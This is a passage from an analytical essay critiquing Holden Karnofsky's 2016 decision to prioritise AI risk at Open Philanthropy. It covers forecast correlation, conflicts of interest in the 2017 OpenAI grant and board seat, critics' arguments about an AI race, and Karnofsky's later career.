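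Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. If *n* estimates have errors of the same size, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of *r*, the average of the estimates is as informative as this number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Six researchers contributed to the forecast. They would count as six independent forecasters if *r* were 0, but only as 6/4, or one and a half, if it were 0.6. Nobody knows the real correlation, but people who have spent months discussing the same list of problems will share many of their errors.

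Karnofsky reasonably answered that the work was slow, speculative and unlikely to help anyone's career. He doubted that a diverse group of leading researchers would agree to do it, and if they did, it might take years. He thought it would be foolish to ignore the detailed discussions he had access to just because the people in them were his friends. That justifies listening to them, but it doesn't establish how much weight to give them, and the 25 conversations with outside researchers were too short to settle that.

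### The same standard for other causes

Karnofsky didn't relax his standards only for AI. GiveWell had opened its research to every sector in 2011, and he had argued publicly about how to treat uncertain estimates for years before the AI decision. By 2016 he had become more interested in simple arguments that have no clear flaw but lead to conclusions many people dislike. He also cited the cases for immigration policy and land use reform as examples, and Open Philanthropy had investigated and adopted both causes. It judged all its causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability.

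Karnofsky was less even-handed when he compared AI with other technologies that might transform the world. He listed several candidates, including much better control of the human body and brain, very cheap clean energy, radically improved manufacturing, and social science good enough to change how people live. He thought most were not much more likely than transformative AI to arrive within 20 years, and that AI might speed up nearly all of them. But he admitted that he hadn't investigated many of them to his satisfaction. He had the results of a year of work on AI forecasts and a list of the remaining obstacles from a group of researchers, while the other technologies had mostly received what he called "informal effort".

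This matters because one of his reasons for choosing AI was that nobody could name a concrete obstacle that would clearly take decades to overcome. For meat grown from stem cells, he could name several, such as slow experiments and regulation. The contrast may be real, but it would be more convincing if six enthusiastic specialists in another field had also had months to look for a quick way past its obstacles.

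Karnofsky turned his mistake about AI into a general rule, which was to spend longer investigating the next important-sounding idea that lacked expert support. It is impossible to judge from AI alone whether he meant this, since the rule would test his commitment only when it led him to an idea that his friends didn't already like.

### Reasons that other people could check

Karnofsky explained how far an outsider could verify each part of his forecast. Readers could look up the expert surveys and the trends in computing power. With some technical help, they could confirm that deep learning had made major advances. They could also ask experts whether AI might need only a few general insights, though he expected them to say that nobody knew.

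None of this was enough to support a 10% chance within 20 years. That estimate depended on the unpublished list of core open problems and on his trust in the people who wrote it. He believed they were strong researchers, knew what the rest of the field was doing, and reported its opinions accurately. The only ways he could think of for a reader to reach the same view were to form close relationships with their own technical advisers or to become an expert.

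Readers could check nearly everything except the most important part, the undocumented conversations that led Karnofsky to his 2016 conclusion. In 2012 he had stressed that his criticism of the Institute contained no private information, and anyone could look up his sources and argue with him, as hundreds of commenters did. The 2016 conclusion was much more consequential. He was open about the missing documentation, which helps readers decide how far to trust the result, but they still can't check what was said. He therefore passes this test only in part.

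Readers once had to trust Karnofsky's opinion of Amodei's and Olah's ability, but it has since become easier to check. Both went on to help found Anthropic, and few people would now dispute that they understood where AI research was heading. This supports Karnofsky's opinion, but it has no bearing on whether the three influenced one another too much.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, 60 times the size of its first grant to MIRI. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, took on oversight of its safety and governance work. The grant came ten months after the decision to prioritize AI, so it can't have caused that decision. But it shows how Open Philanthropy handled an overlap between its judgement and its leader's private life.

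OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger partnership in response. Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended mainly on the partnership, not on what the money would buy. It wanted to be close to one of the few organizations outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top researchers. If such AI arrived within 20 years, it thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group working only on safety. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

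Open Philanthropy hadn't always agreed with OpenAI. When OpenAI launched, it emphasized spreading AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought it might prove important to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected there might be some later.

The page also discloses that Amodei and Christiano, both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, worked at OpenAI and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London AI lab, as the best candidates for a partnership, largely on its technical advisers' opinions. At least two of those advisers thus worked for the organization that received the money. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI labs and safety groups, and it gave readers enough information to discount the advice. But the page describes no recusal,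 and disclosure can't show whether people without these ties would have made the same decision.

Such ties can be hard to avoid in a small field. Ben Hoffman, a blogger and one of the grant's sharpest critics, mentioned that he too had once been Christiano's housemate. A foundation that refused advice from anyone with a connection would have had few knowledgeable people left to ask. The foundation could still have let someone other than Karnofsky make the final decision and said publicly who that was.

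#### Hoffman's criticism

In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research was leading towards superintelligence. If it was, DeepMind, which had been comfortably ahead, now had a close competitor and less time to check its work, and OpenAI's publications would help other groups that might care less about safety. If it was not, which Hoffman thought more likely, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and attention away from the groups working on the long-term problem. He added that the grant would use up much of the time Karnofsky had for AI safety.

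Days later, Hoffman (2017) suggested in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement in return for the seat. The $30 million from Open Philanthropy was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Some people concluded that Open Philanthropy had got the seat cheaply, but Hoffman reasoned that if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted something else. He thought a newcomer looking for somewhere to give would see that the best-known funder in AI safety supported OpenAI, and would assume that people worried about AI did too.

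Commenters offered more innocent explanations for the grant. OpenAI had been pledged $1 billion but might not have had it in the bank, so the grant money may have mattered. The grant could also have been a trial of the partnership, or a fee that made it easier for OpenAI to refuse board seats to others. One commenter saw no evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, since it already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Hoffman replied that several of these explanations implied that Open Philanthropy had misled the public about its reasons, and that he was considering only the reasons it had given.

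An anonymous answer in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, gave a simpler defence. Young organizations often give board seats to their major backers, and according to this answer, OpenAI's Sam Altman had been glad to have Open Philanthropy join but would not have minded a refusal. If so, OpenAI gave up little by granting the seat, and there is less need to look for a hidden payment. This weakens Hoffman's argument about the price but doesn't address his argument about a race.

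The race is also the more serious problem for Karnofsky's consistency. In 2012 he advised donors to withhold money from the Institute partly because he thought its work, if it had any effect, would probably increase the danger. The same concern applied with more force to a lab that was trying to build very capable AI. Yet on the grant page, Open Philanthropy explained at length how the partnership could help without discussing whether supporting OpenAI could speed up a race. It left the question of whether OpenAI was a positive force to the review at the end of the three years. Open Philanthropy may well have considered the danger and concluded that a voice on the board was worth it, but readers couldn't tell, because it said its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate.

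#### What became of the seat

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. His wife, Daniela Amodei, had worked at OpenAI and then helped found Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and she left the board.

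Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that the board seat was meant to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. It is hard to tell whether it did, because outsiders rarely see what a director persuades a board to do or prevents it from doing. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important, and that was a reason to want influence over it. But a foundation could still fail to get lasting influence, or could help strengthen the organization it is worried about.

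### Was he too slow?

People who had worried about AI for years had a different complaint. One commenter on Hoffman's post, who disclosed a friendship with someone connected to both organizations, described the early worriers' resentment. They had suffered socially for their views, and when the subject became respectable, the money went to more presentable people who had dismissed it three years before. The commenter compared this to being told that you were losing because you played badly, then seeing the rules change just as you were about to win. The commenter added that who would do the most good was a separate question, and that the latecomers might be more effective.

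A delay in funding can matter a lot if early money helps a field grow. Suppose a field doubles in size every two years once a major funder arrives. If the funder had arrived three years earlier, the field would be 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as large at every later date. Real fields don't grow this smoothly, and in 2012 GiveWell Labs had little money and few projects to choose from. But compounding growth is why someone who expected AGI soon would mind a delay of a few years.

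Karnofsky could also have tested his explanation for the experts' silence sooner. GiveWell interviewed a few AI researchers in early 2014. Nothing prevented him from asking the same questions in 2012, when he believed that the researchers had strong counterarguments and was about to rely on that belief in public. A dozen interviews would have taken much less time than the year of reading and discussion he had already put in.

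Karnofsky accepted part of the complaint. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that many people had put in comparable time, educated themselves better than he had, and rationally disagreed with him. He hoped to recognize the next such cause faster. He still didn't think he could easily have changed his mind sooner, which is hard to reconcile with the interviews he could have held.

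The harm done by Karnofsky's advice to withhold funds is harder to estimate. MIRI spent about $500,000 in 2011 and had a budget of roughly $2 million by 2016, so donors clearly didn't abandon it, but it might have grown faster without the post. The post may also have helped, since Muehlhauser agreed with many of the complaints and was already working on them. Karnofsky had hoped that MIRI would persuade him, that it would improve, or that its supporters would move their money to something better, and it did improve. His advice would have done the most harm if MIRI's research had been close to success, but MIRI later said that it wasn't.

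### Was he too lenient?

A sceptic can argue that Karnofsky's original standards were right. In 2012 he wanted expert support, feedback and a record of achievement. By 2016 he had decided that none of these was essential, and the cause that benefited was one several of his friends believed in. Such standards protect people from arguments that sound convincing but can't be tested, and they only work if people keep to them when they meet such an argument.

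According to some people in the field, expert opinion was also less favourable than Open Philanthropy's conversations suggested. One commenter on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* wrote that most machine-learning researchers regarded people who worried about superintelligence as uneducated cranks. Another, who had worked at a machine-learning start-up, disagreed, saying that colleagues there had taken the problem seriously enough to debate it over lunch but thought their own systems were nowhere near it. Both are anecdotes, though the second fits what Open Philanthropy heard, which was mostly mild sympathy from people who hadn't given the subject much time.

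Karnofsky still considered the old standard of insisting on proven charities highly defensible for donors with little time, and GiveWell continued to recommend such charities. A foundation with full-time staff can investigate a speculative cause for years, so it can reasonably take risks that he wouldn't recommend to someone who gives once a year.

This defence works only if the investigation replaces the safeguards that the foundation gives up. The investigation did this for MIRI's research, since Open Philanthropy paid for outside reviews, published them and gave less than it had considered giving. It partly did this for the forecast of transformative AI. The OpenAI grant is the weakest case, because the foundation relied on interested advisers for its largest commitment in the field and kept much of its reasoning private. Karnofsky said that his reasons for changing his mind were "far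 from conclusive", and that he wouldn't necessarily think readers were unreasonable if they kept his old views.

### Karnofsky since 2016

Karnofsky became more confident in the case for AI risk. In 2021 he published *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays arguing that AI could make this century the most important in human history. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. In 2023 he stopped running Open Philanthropy to work on AI risk directly, and he left the organization in 2024. After a period at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he joined Anthropic in January 2025 and has worked there on its policies for managing the risks of more capable models.

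By 2023 Karnofsky was disclosing a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so it can't have influenced the 2016 decision. His present interests do affect how much weight to give what he now says about that decision. His younger self would also have examined his current position closely, since he works for a company that builds some of the world's most capable AI agents and says it does so to make AI safer.

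His successors aren't neutral either. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that transformative AI might be only a few years away, while explaining why it planned to spend more on a strategy it had inherited from him. An independent review of the 2016 decision would need the list of core open problems to judge whether the researchers had good reasons to think so few breakthroughs remained.
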